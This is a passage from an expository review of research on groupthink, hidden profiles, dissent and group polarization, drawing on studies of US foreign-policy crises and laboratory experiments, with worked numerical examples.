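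So Welch could not overturn the study with the missile crisis alone, but he chose his case well, because if the best-documented crisis rested on incomplete sources, the others probably did too. Random errors in the scores usually weaken a correlation, so they would not explain why Herek and colleagues found one. But the correlation would be too strong if the sources described successful groups too favorably and failed groups too harshly. The early accounts of Kennedy's crises do lean this way. Robert Kennedy's memoir presents ExComm as a group of equals reasoning together, while Schlesinger's is full of regret about the Bay of Pigs.

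### Which of Janis's causes hold up

In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested earlier steps in Janis's theory by analysing what leaders said in public during five of Janis's cases, including the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban Missile Crisis. Esser reports that leaders in the groupthink cases spoke about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more than leaders in the other cases. But they were no more negative about their opponents, although the theory predicts that they should be. According to Aldag and Fuller, Tetlock attributed this to his method, since public statements may not reveal differences in how leaders really saw the enemy. The same doubt applies to his two positive results, because a president defending a war has good reasons to speak simply in public, whatever his advisers said in private.

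Tetlock and four colleagues published a more ambitious study in 1992, using a technique called a Q-sort. Coders rank a fixed set of statements about group behavior from least to most characteristic of a particular group. The team did this for ten decisions, basing each ranking on a book or article's account of the group. They then compared the rankings with profiles of an ideal groupthink group and an ideally careful one.

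The comparison supported Janis's classification of all seven of his own cases. It also classified Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, as Janis had suspected. But two rescue missions that Janis had suggested did not fit: President Ford's attempt to free the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship that Cambodian forces had captured, and President Carter's attempt to free the American hostages in Iran. An earlier and more casual analysis had found all eight symptoms in the Iran decision, but Esser thinks the Q-sort result is more persuasive. It is somewhat reassuring that the method did not label the Iran mission groupthink even though the mission failed. But the books behind the Q-sorts were also written with hindsight, and some of their authors may have read Janis.

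The team then estimated how strong each link in Janis's chain was. Faults in a group's structure and procedure strongly predicted agreement-seeking, which predicted the symptoms, which predicted the defects. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to agreement-seeking. Ten decisions are few for estimating this many links, and using several books about the same crisis does not add more cases.

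In *Antecedents of groupthink*, Schafer and Crichlow (1996) returned to the 19 crises that Herek and colleagues had scored and found that five conditions preceded the defects: a leader with no tradition of impartiality, a group with no tradition of methodical procedure, an inflated view of the group, closed minds, and pressure to agree. The last three are the families into which Janis sorted his symptoms, so an observer could check only the leader's habits and the group's procedures before a meeting starts. The table compares these results with those of McCauley, who looked for the best predictors of groupthink in eight decisions. Tetlock's team merged the four faults of structure and procedure into one measure.

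| Condition | McCauley, 8 decisions | Tetlock's team, 10 decisions | Schafer and Crichlow, 19 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Not a predictor, since all eight groups had it | Weak link | Not among the five that held |
| Insulation from outsiders | Among the best predictors | Strong link, as part of the merged measure | Not among the five that held |
| Leader who pushes an option | Among the best predictors | Strong link, as part of the merged measure | Linked to defects |
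| No methodical procedure | Not among the best predictors | Strong link, as part of the merged measure | Linked to defects |
| Members alike in background and outlook | Among the best predictors | Strong link, as part of the merged measure | No link |
| Stressful situation | Not a predictor | Weak link | No link with a recent failure |

The results for cohesion are the most damaging to Janis. Aldag and Fuller note that he considered at least moderate cohesion necessary for groupthink. But a correlation is a poor test of a necessary condition, particularly when every group is cohesive, as in McCauley's cases. A group that fell into groupthink without being cohesive would be better evidence against him.

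Raven thought he had found a case of groupthink without cohesion in Nixon's White House. He concluded that the twelve men around the president were not especially fond of each other, but were held together by loyalty to Nixon and a wish to belong. Janis replied that only five of them were the real decision-makers, and that those five got on well when they made the crucial decisions. The political scientist Paul 't Hart reached a conclusion similar to Raven's about the Iran–Contra affair, in which Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran. He argued that they went along with what they thought the president wanted, and that strong ties to a leader can replace team spirit. If an analyst can choose who belongs to the group after reading about how its members got on, it is very difficult to prove that cohesion is unnecessary.

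Almost all these groups were fairly close, so cohesion cannot explain why some decided badly and others well, but the case studies cannot rule out that it does harm. McCauley's classification of the Bay of Pigs is consistent with this, since he thought the advisers had agreed in public without being convinced in private. The documents on that decision also suggest that the advisers acted more from deference and fear of seeming soft than from affection for the group.

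A leader who pushes an option and a lack of methodical procedure have the most consistent support, but the evidence is weaker than 19 crises suggests because the period from 1947 to 1973 covers only five presidents. Traditions of impartial leadership and methodical work belong more to an administration than to a single crisis, so the study has closer to five independent observations of them. If Eisenhower's crises went better than Johnson's, for example, a formal committee system could explain this, but so could many other differences between the two men and their times.

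Procedures may also reflect the person who chose them. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, a review of research on advisers, observe that leaders design the process partly to control how much influence their advisers have. A president who has already made up his mind may both skip the methodical review and choose badly, so imposing a review on him might achieve little. *Explaining groupthink* (1999) used press conferences to measure three traits of the presidents in 19 Cold War crises. Only conceptual complexity, roughly a readiness to see several sides of an issue, was strongly linked to the way decisions were made. If that trait affects both the procedures and the decisions, part of the apparent effect of procedure is really an effect of the trait.

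### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Even a small bias from knowing how a crisis ended can make process and outcome look related. Suppose that process had no effect on outcomes, that half the crises ended badly, and that the number of real defects had a standard deviation of 1.5. If coders found one extra defect on average in the failures, the correlation between defects and failure would be about 0.32. With two extra defects, it would be about 0.55, which would look like solid evidence in a study of 19 cases.

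Beckner's (2012) thesis, *Decision-Making during National Security Crisis*, shows how hard it is to avoid this problem with famous cases. It compared the Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Vietnam under Kennedy, and found poorer decision-making processes in the cases with more groupthink. All three cases had the same president, which makes them easier to compare. Beckner judges that Kennedy's team went back to making poor decisions over Vietnam, which complicates the idea that it learned from the Bay of Pigs. But the outcomes of all three cases are well known, and with so few cases, changing one verdict would remove the pattern.

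The choice of cases adds another distortion. Esser counted ten well-documented cases of groupthink and five of groups that avoided it. The ratio doesn't show how common groupthink is, because researchers mostly looked for it in disasters. Among the studies in his table that applied the theory to a single new case, only one concluded that the group had avoided groupthink. It examined the jury in the drug trial of the carmaker John DeLorean, and Neck and Moorhead thought the jury's methodical procedures had protected it. Researchers would need to examine many ordinary decisions, including forgotten ones, to learn how often agreement-seeking groups do well. Herek and colleagues avoided the worst of this bias by including both successes and failures, but they still covered only crises important enough for historians to have written about.

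For decisions that risk catastrophe, the outcome scores have a more basic flaw, because a near miss counts as a success. If Kennedy was right that the odds of war were at least one in three, the missile crisis ended well partly by chance, but a scorer who looks at American interests and the level of conflict afterwards would still rate it highly. None of the 19 crises ended in nuclear war, but by the usual 95 per cent standard, that record is compatible with a risk as high as 15 per cent in each crisis. We can therefore learn something from these studies about how groups avoid ordinary policy failures, but very little about how they avoid rare disasters.

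### Larger datasets and declassified records

One way to reduce hindsight bias is to use records that people made before they knew the outcome. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost et al., 2024) uses records of 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. According to the appendix, *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), the records came from archives and from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's published series of diplomatic documents. Jost and co-authors used machine learning to estimate how hawkish 1,134 of the participants were. They argue that although the president makes the decision, advisers' attitudes to force affect what the country does because advisers express them in meetings.

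The study raises a possibility that Janis's followers mostly ignored, though it doesn't test groupthink. A committee may choose force because its members were already hawks, however methodical its procedure. Janis listed similar outlooks among the causes of groupthink, but hawks can agree on force without any pressure from the group. The records are also imperfect, because note-takers drop and reword much of what they hear, as Gibson found.

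Keller, Yang and James (2022), in *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, coded how decisions were made in every American case in the International Crisis Behavior dataset. After allowing for structural factors such as the difference in power between the two sides, they found that the leader's traits, the way the advisers were organised and the political context affected how severe American violence was and how central it was to handling the crisis. Violence is easier to score than the national interest, so hindsight has less room to distort the scores. But the level of violence doesn't show whether a decision was good, because a president who avoids violence by giving in to a threat gets the same score as one who persuades the other side to back down.

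## Experiments on conformity, withheld information and dissent

Studies of past crises link flawed group decision-making to leaders who push a particular option. Researchers can test that link in a laboratory by training one leader to push and another to hold back, then giving both groups the same problem. Esser reviews eleven laboratory studies of groupthink. Nearly every researcher used a different task, and no study tested the whole theory. The results on leaders are still fairly consistent, but those on cohesion, which Janis thought was the most important cause, are contradictory.

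### Friends, strangers and directive leaders

In 1977 Flowers asked groups to play school administrators who had to deal with an ageing teacher unable to keep order in class. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers. An accomplice of the experimenter led each group, in either a directive or an open style. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so Flowers could count how many the group mentioned. Groups with directive leaders used fewer facts and suggested fewer solutions. Whether the members were friends made no difference. Flowers did not measure the quality of the decisions.

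Leana's 1985 experiment gave similar results for leaders. Her groups had to decide in what order a company should lay off six employees. Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to go along with a leader who announced a preference early. In private, though, their members agreed less with that solution than members of other groups did with theirs. They were conforming without being persuaded, which is what McCauley thought had happened before the Bay of Pigs. Contrary to Janis's view of cohesion, groups that had worked together on class projects held back fewer facts than groups that had not.

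In 1992, Turner and three colleagues tested how cohesion and threat affect group decisions. Their groups had to work out how to raise the output of an assembly team with an ageing member who slowed everyone else down. The researchers built cohesion by having members discuss what they had in common and wear group labels. They created a threat by saying they would film the discussion and show the tape in training classes if the group did badly. Two raters scored the solutions. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, as Janis would predict. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat also made poor decisions, and the cohesive groups reported less self-censorship, contrary to his theory.

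In a further experiment, Turner's team gave some of the threatened groups an excuse in advance for doing badly, and these groups made better decisions. Turner and her colleague Pratkanis think groupthink is a group's attempt to protect a good image of itself. If so, a committee that has publicly staked its reputation on a plan is at greater risk of groupthink than one whose members merely like each other.

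In 1994, Mullen and three colleagues combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between group cohesion and decision quality. However, their data suggest that cohesion may be harmful in larger groups, and also when it comes from members liking each other rather than from commitment to the task or pride in the group.

Cohesion probably has mixed effects because it affects doubtful members in two opposite ways. People who feel secure in a group are less afraid to speak up, but they may also care more about its harmony and reputation. An average can hide both effects. Suppose judges score decisions out of ten. Without a threat, cohesive groups score 7 and other groups score 5. Under threat, the scores are reversed. Cohesion changes scores by two points in each condition, but its average effect is zero. Turner's results roughly followed this pattern.

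The researchers also created cohesion in different ways. Some recruited friends, some offered a prize to the best group, and some falsely told members that their personalities were compatible. Turner's team objected that most of these methods do not make people see themselves as a group. Callaway and Esser found no effect at first, then regrouped their data by how close members said they felt. In that analysis, moderately close groups had made the best decisions, and very close groups without a set procedure had made the worst. This result is suggestive, but they found it only after analysing the data in more than one way.

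Familiarity can even help when members know different things. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify a suspect from a set of clues. Strangers did best when everybody had the same clues. When some clues belonged to only one member each, groups that included people who knew each other did best because they pooled their information, while strangers tended to just add up their opinions.

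Self-censorship is also hard to measure by asking people, since no member can see what another is keeping quiet. Richardson tried a commercial groupthink questionnaire in 1994 and found that answers to questions about the same symptom were barely consistent with one another. Counting the facts that members know but never mention is much more reliable, though it also includes facts left out for reasons other than self-censorship.

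### A worked example of a hidden profile

Suppose three managers have to decide whether to keep a chemical plant running. All three know that the plant passed its last inspection and that production has been steady. Only the engineer knows that a valve stuck last night, only the medical officer knows that two workers felt dizzy, and only the buyer knows that a supplier has recalled some of the gas sensors. Each of them can easily explain away the one warning sign they know about.

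Suppose, for example, that a leak initially seems as likely as not. Each reassuring fact is three times as likely if the plant is sound, each warning sign is three times as likely if it is leaking, and all five are independent.

| | Engineer | Medical officer | Buyer | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring facts known | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Warning signs known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Odds that the plant is sound | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
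| Chance of a leak | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

The managers would vote unanimously to keep going, and averaging their estimates would still give 25 per cent. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help either. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* explains why with a similar example about a criminal suspect, in which all three people are confident because of the same two facts, so their votes are not independent.

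Most managers would stop at a 25 per cent chance of a deadly leak, so a rarer danger makes the example more realistic. Suppose the chance of a leak is 1 per cent before anyone learns anything. Each manager alone would then put it at about 0.3 per cent, but if they pooled what they knew, they would put it at about 3 per cent. If stopping is worthwhile above 1 per cent, each manager would wrongly vote to carry on. The leak would be unlikely even on the pooled estimate, so none of them would feel they were ignoring an obvious danger.

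The warning signs are also less likely to come up. Suppose each manager has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. Somebody will mention a given reassuring fact 78 per cent of the time, because three people know it. Each warning sign will come up only 40 per cent of the time, and all three will come up about 6 per cent of the time. Adding people who know only the reassuring facts widens the gap. In a committee of ten, somebody would mention each reassuring fact more than 99 per cent of the time, while the chance for each warning sign would still be 40 per cent.

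### What groups do with hidden profiles

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed that discussions sample facts in roughly this way, and that members also prefer to mention facts supporting the option they already like. To test this, they asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while each rival had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

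Members of some groups read all the information about the candidates. In the other groups, each member read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each member. Some of these groups got facts that inclined all four members towards the same rival, and the rest got facts that split the members between the two rivals. The researchers warned everybody that other members might have information they lacked.

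| What members knew | Members preferring the best candidate before discussion | After discussion | Groups that chose him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial facts, leaning towards one rival | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial facts, split between the rivals | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion rarely corrected the members' first impressions. Of the 56 groups that reached a decision, 52 chose a candidate who had started with at least as many supporters as anyone else. Afterwards, members of groups with partial facts remembered more of the winner's good points, though most of them had already read these before the meeting. Only seven of the groups with partial facts chose the best candidate, and all seven included at least two people who had preferred him from the start.

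Later researchers have found this repeatedly. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information. Jarrett (2009), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a larger analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, covering 72 studies and 4,795 groups, in which groups that shared more of what only one or a few members knew tended to decide better. Able groups might both share more and decide better, so this alone doesn't prove that sharing helps. But *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that when groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching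 award, only the amount they discussed of the information that not all members had beforehand affected how well they did.

People may have social reasons for repeating what everybody knows. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, group members seem to think better of each other's abilities when they mention facts the whole group recognises. Leaders, experts and others of high status don't need the approval, and they bring up unshared facts more than other members do. If this carries over to government, a committee is most likely to miss what its junior members know. Schlesinger was in a junior member's position in 1961, when he feared that pressing his objections would make him look like a nuisance.

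Members also stick to their first preference even without group pressure. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* reports an experiment in which people working individually on hidden profiles were more likely to identify the best option if they listed and organised all the information about the options. So a group that shares every fact may still choose wrongly unless its members reconsider the options.

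Sharika and colleagues' own groups did much better than most. The researchers gave groups of three to six strangers up to 15 minutes to choose a university lecturer, and measured their heart rates. Of the 44 groups they analysed, 23 chose correctly. A classifier based on how closely members' heart rates moved together during the discussion told successful groups from unsuccessful ones with about 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent when it used heart rates from before the discussion. The shared heart-rate patterns may reflect how engaged the members were, but the result doesn't show that engagement caused the success.

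The high success rate may be partly due to the instructions, in which the researchers told participants that exactly one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may be less prone to overlook unshared facts if they believe their problem has a provable answer. Crisis committees don't have that belief. Kennedy's advisers could not check whether a blockade was correct or agree to weigh every consideration equally.

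### Dissent, sincere and assigned

Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better when their members disagreed at the start, since arguing should bring out more facts. In their experiment, the split groups did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, thought this was a poor test, because giving people different facts does not reliably make them disagree.

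Brodbeck and colleagues found in 2002 that half of their three-person groups solved a hidden profile when each member preferred a different option, compared with only 5 per cent when one member disagreed with the other two and none when all three agreed. There were only three options, so one member of each fully divided group must have preferred the right one. Those groups might have succeeded because they argued, or just because the best option had a supporter.

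In a 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, three of them equally attractive but inferior to the fourth. The members of a group could therefore each prefer a different candidate and all be wrong. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Groups that disagreed found it significantly more often, even if nobody had preferred it at the start, and they did better still if somebody had. Having one dissenter against two helped as much as a three-way split. The benefit came mainly from more intense discussion, and partly from a more balanced use of the facts.

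So a dissenter can improve a decision without being right. ExComm's members disagreed openly in its first week, much more than the advisers of April 1961 had. But a committee can't produce sincere disagreement on demand. If its members really agree, the obvious substitute is a devil's advocate.

In 2001 Nemeth and her colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with people assigned to dissent. The sincere dissenter led others to think of more and better solutions. A likely reason is that people take an objection less seriously when they know the speaker is playing a part. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that such research has tested individuals exposed to a dissenting opinion, sometimes only on paper, and that group discussion may work differently.

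Assigned disagreement can still be better than none. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared groups that sought consensus with groups that used one of two kinds of staged argument. In devil's advocacy, some members attacked the others' plan. In dialectical inquiry, they also had to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Both methods produced better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the result. *Uncovering hidden profiles* likewise reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better choices than groups that talked freely, but had more personal friction. That could be a serious problem for advisers who then have to carry out the policy together.

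The evidence for devil's advocates is weaker in hidden profiles, where the decisive facts are scattered among the members. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, cite a review by Sohrab and colleagues that found no robust effect of devil's advocates, structured discussion or training on decisions in these cases. They add that the favourable result for advocacy came from a subset of only 25 groups. A devil's advocate can expose a bad assumption in a report that everybody has read, but cannot mention a stuck valve that only the engineer knows about. The advocate may prompt the engineer to mention it, but that is much less certain.

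Coffeng's team ran their own test with 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in 47 groups of three. Each group had to choose a manager from three candidates. Between them, the members knew seven good points and three bad ones about the best candidate, and four good and six bad about each of the others. Each member had only some of this information, and that part favoured the wrong candidates. Fifteen groups assigned each member a different candidate to argue for, eight drew up a list of pros and cons, and the other 24 discussed the choice without a set procedure. Only a fifth of the groups chose the best candidate, and those using a procedure did no better than the rest.

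Members who had used a procedure were more convinced that they had weighed the pros and cons properly. This is worrying, because a committee could use such a procedure to reassure itself and outsiders without deciding any better. But with about two dozen groups on each side of the comparison, the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit. It had a good chance of detecting an improvement only if the procedure raised the success rate from about 20 per cent to well over half.

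### Which of Janis's remedies have evidence

Janis recommended his remedies as a package, but researchers have mostly tested them one at a time, and some not at all.

| Remedy | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The leader states no preference at the start | Five experiments in Esser's review | Four found that less dominant leaders got more facts or options out of the group; one was mixed |
| Subgroups under different chairmen | No direct test among Esser's eleven; dialectical inquiry is similar | Better recommendations than consensus, but less satisfaction |
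| Outside experts | One study of isolated groups | Isolated groups considered fewer options and decided worse, but consulted experts more |
| Devil's advocate | Many experiments | Often better than consensus; no robust gain in hidden profiles |
| Second-chance meeting | No direct test among Esser's eleven | Unknown |

Neutral leadership has the most consistent support, but only for its effect on the meeting. Two of the five experiments measured decision quality, and Esser lists no effect of leadership on it in either. A group with more facts will probably decide better, and the hidden-profile studies support this, but no experiment in his review shows a neutral leader bringing out more facts and the group deciding better as a result.

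The single study relevant to outside experts suggests that isolation is bad for a group, but it does not show whether an expert's visit helps, or what happens if members ignore the advice, as ExComm largely ignored Bohlen's. Experts could help more with hidden profiles if they bring a fact that no member has, but they could also share the group's mistaken assumption.

The chemical plant example shows why a second-chance meeting might help, though nobody has tested this properly. If a second discussion gives each manager another independent 40 per cent chance of mentioning a warning sign, the chance that all three signs come out rises from about 6 per cent to 26 per cent. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because members will have heard the shared facts several times and will have a decision to defend. Leana counted the facts and solutions her groups raised after deciding, but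 she was testing cohesion and leadership, and did not compare groups that met again with groups that did not.

Kroon and her colleagues tested another measure, telling members that they would have to answer for the decision. In 1991 they asked people to play prison administrators dealing with the aftermath of a riot. Members who expected to be accountable, especially individually, had more trouble agreeing, tried harder to influence each other and took fewer risks. They also made better decisions, judged against what two experts thought was best. In a second experiment in 1992, accountability made influence more equal in groups of men but not in groups of women. Someone who can veto a plan because they will be blamed for it has a strong reason to speak, but an equally strong reason to avoid whichever option would look worse in an inquiry, even if that option is less dangerous.

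### Students as stand-ins for officials

Many participants in these experiments were students in groups that met once, for perhaps an hour, with nothing at stake. The evidence only partly supports the objection that officials would do better. Coffeng's board members were well paid, professionally trained and experienced in making decisions together, and most of their groups still failed. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article about group decisions in children's heart clinics, cites evidence that clinical teams are more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis in cases with a hidden profile than in comparable cases without one. Experience doesn't seem to stop people from relying on information they already share.

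Time is a more important difference. Sharika and colleagues stopped their groups after 15 minutes, whereas ExComm met for days, with staff collecting information between meetings. In the chemical plant example, four fresh discussions would give about a 66 per cent chance that all three warning signs come out. Briefings also give all the officials much of the intelligence at the start. The experiments are therefore more informative about facts that never reach a briefing, such as the Bay of Pigs inspectors' estimate that the chance of surprise was only 15 per cent.

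Most of the tasks also fixed the options in advance. Esser considers such tasks less than ideal because participants only have to choose from a list. Kennedy's advisers had to come up with options, and the blockade began as a proposed follow-up to an air strike. Experiments that ask people to rank candidates provide little evidence on whether dissent helps a group invent a better option, though Nemeth's results on creativity suggest that it may.

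Nobody knows whether mortal danger would make a group more careful or less. People may search harder for facts when a mistake could kill them. But Turner's groups did worse when they were both cohesive and under threat, and the threat was only that a training class might see them on film. Schafer and Crichlow found that stress made little difference in real foreign policy crises, but they had no comparison groups facing the same problems calmly.

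The experiments also assume that members are honest. A participant with the missing fact would have no reason to hide it if somebody asked the right question. Dulles and his colleagues had a reason to hide facts in 1961, because they feared that an argument would turn Kennedy against the landing. Dissent and extra meetings can bring out what people have forgotten to mention or thought unimportant, but someone who wants the plan to go ahead can prepare for the questions.

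## Experiments and models of group polarization and voting

Group polarization and correlated errors can mislead a committee even when its members are open and honest. Psychologists have studied polarization since the 1960s. The mathematics of voting is much older, and researchers can use it to work out when a majority is more likely to be right than a single member.

### From the risky shift to polarization

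Stoner (1961) tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals in his MIT master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Participants read about imaginary people choosing between a safe option and a risky but more attractive one, and marked the lowest chance of success at which they would advise taking the risk. In one dilemma of this type, a writer who makes a comfortable living from westerns considers attempting a serious novel. Small groups then discussed each dilemma and agreed on an answer. The groups usually accepted worse odds than their members had, on average, when alone. Other researchers got the same result with people of many ages and occupations in a dozen countries, and psychologists called it the risky shift.

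One early explanation was that a group shares the blame for a bad outcome, so each member feels freer to gamble. Runyan, in *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, asked groups to agree on a gamble involving an outside person. The groups were made up of either friends or strangers, and they either made binding decisions or only gave advice. Friends took more risk than strangers, and groups giving advice took more than groups that decided. It made no difference whether the outside person was real or hypothetical. This is weak evidence that a president's advisers would recommend more risk than a committee that had to decide for itself, because the thesis studied gambles and Kennedy's advisers could hardly expect to escape a nuclear war.

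Researchers soon found that some groups became more cautious after discussion, which shared blame cannot explain. In one dilemma, a father of two with a secure but poorly paid job and no savings considers selling his life insurance to buy a speculative stock. Most people advise him to be careful, and after a discussion they want even better odds before recommending the purchase.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in opinions that involved no risk. The French students they studied mildly approved of President de Gaulle and mildly disapproved of Americans, and discussion strengthened both attitudes. This suggested that risky and cautious shifts were both cases of group polarization.

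*Group-Induced Extremization* (Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, 1973) reviewed ten published studies. In a typical one, four people rated an item privately, discussed it, and agreed on a joint rating. Three of the studies collected private ratings again afterward and found that the shift from the first private ratings to the joint rating had lasted. People who rated the items twice without a discussion did not shift. The table gives some of the averages, including those from Myers and Bishop's groups of more and less prejudiced high school students and from dilemmas that Fraser, Gouge and Billig used. On the dilemmas, 1 is the riskiest answer.

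| Study | Item | Scale | Before | After | Shift as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, 1969 | De Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 5% |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, 1969 | Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 8% |
| Myers and Bishop, 1970 | Race relations, more prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 | 11% |
| Myers and Bishop, 1970 | Race relations, less prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | 3% |
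| Fraser, Gouge and Billig, 1971 | Dilemmas where people leaned towards risk | 1 to 7 | 2.42 | 1.67 | 13% |
| Fraser, Gouge and Billig, 1971 | Dilemmas where people leaned towards caution | 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 5.45 | 3% |

The shifts are modest and vary a good deal. In Fraser's experiment, the shift towards caution was too small to rule out chance, so a committee that leans towards restraint should not rely on discussion to strengthen that leaning.

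### Why discussion moves people

Psychologists have proposed two main mechanisms for group polarization. On the persuasive-arguments account, members who lean one way mostly know arguments for that side. When they share these arguments, each member hears some new ones and becomes more convinced. In a 1971 experiment, Myers and Bishop found that 76 per cent of the arguments favoured the side that people already preferred. On the social-comparison account, people want to hold the admired view at least as firmly as their peers do. Once they discover that the others are also in favour, they move further to avoid seeming lukewarm.

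The two accounts make different predictions about an evenly split group. Comparison should move the halves apart, because each half compares itself with its own side. Arguments should move them together, because each half hears good points it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in evenly split groups. The halves moved strongly together, and the usual polarization also appeared but was much smaller.

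This was good evidence for the role of arguments, though it did not rule out comparison. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone are an adequate explanation. It responds to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that comparison gave people the motive to shift and arguments made it easier. In a 1986 meta-analysis, which combined the published tests statistically, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both mechanisms contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. This suggests that a committee would gain more from hearing new arguments against its preference than from hiding members' positions from each other, though it could easily do both.

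Members may also persuade themselves by repeating their own views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often people stated their own view and how often they heard others speak. Stating a view repeatedly made it more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. This is a concern in long crises such as the Cuban one, when Kennedy's advisers stated their positions repeatedly for days.

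Sometimes a group's average becomes more extreme without anyone becoming more extreme. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people who rate a proposal +5, +2, +1 and −2, an average of 1.5. If the lone opponent moves to 0 and nobody else changes, the average rises to 2. They thought much of the measured polarization came from minorities giving way like this, either because they heard more arguments from the other side or because they felt pressure to conform. Conformity pressure is close to what Janis described, but researchers cannot distinguish its effect from members' views becoming more extreme by looking only at average ratings.

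### Ten members and a risky project

To see how a small shift can change a decision, suppose that ten members rate their willingness to continue a risky project from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. During the discussion, each member's distance from the group average halves, and the average's distance from 5 grows by half. These rules are invented, but they produce a shift about as large as the smaller ones in the experiments.

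| Members | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 8 | 7.2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Two | 7 | 6.7 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Two | 6 | 6.2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Three | 4 | 5.2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| One | 3 | 4.7 | 7 | 5.3 |
| Average | 5.7 | 6.05 | 4.3 | 3.95 |
| Members above 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

In group A the average rises by only 0.35, but a 6–4 majority for continuing becomes 9–1. If the members had moved closer together without changing the average, the three at 4 would have ended at 4.85 and the vote would still have been 6–4. Group B is a mirror image and ends 9–1 for stopping. Both groups discuss the project in the same way, and their first average determines which way they shift. Whoever chooses the members therefore has a lot of influence over the result. If two people at 4 replaced the two enthusiasts at 8 in group A, its first average would be 4.9 and it would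 drift towards stopping.

The drift is less reliable in a group as evenly divided as this one, because its members will hear good arguments on both sides. It is more reliable when eight or nine members lean the same way, but in that case the outcome of the vote was already almost certain.

The voting rule also has its own effect, which *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* separates from the effect of communication. Even before any discussion, a majority vote turns group A's lukewarm 5.7 into a decision to continue.

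The sociologist Noah Friedkin doubted that the average was the right place to look. Friedkin (1999), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, argued that opinions shift because some members have more influence than others. In the simplest version of such a model, members keep adjusting towards each other until they agree, and the agreed rating is a weighted average of their first ratings:

agreed rating = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀

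Here *x* is a member's first rating, *w* is that member's share of the influence, and the shares add up to 1. If the shares are equal, the group agrees on the average of its first ratings. Suppose the chair of group A has 28 per cent of the influence and everyone else has 8 per cent. The group agrees on 6.2 if the chair's first rating was 8, and on 5.2 if it was 3. The second result is below the average first rating of 5.7, although the group leaned towards continuing. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, therefore define a choice shift as any change in the average attitude, and treat polarization as a special case.

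A weighted-average model fits ExComm well, since Kennedy's view counted for far more than anyone else's and discussion did not simply amplify the early majority for bombing. But a weighted average can never be more extreme than the most extreme member's first rating, and Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* reports that group decisions sometimes are. New arguments can cause such shifts. Network models usually produce extreme shifts by assuming that extremists are harder to persuade than moderates. *Choice Shift in Opinion Network Dynamics* presents a model without that assumption, in which members' uncertainty changes along with their opinions.

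### Ordinary groups

In 2005 Baron, who had taken part in the dispute over social comparison, argued in *So Right It's Wrong* that Janis had described real symptoms of groupthink but was wrong to think they required unusual conditions. Polarized opinions, self-censorship and a false sense of agreement also appear in ordinary groups, without a crisis or great warmth among the members. Baron thought it was enough for members to identify with the group, sense which view is normal in it, and lack confidence in their own judgement of the question.

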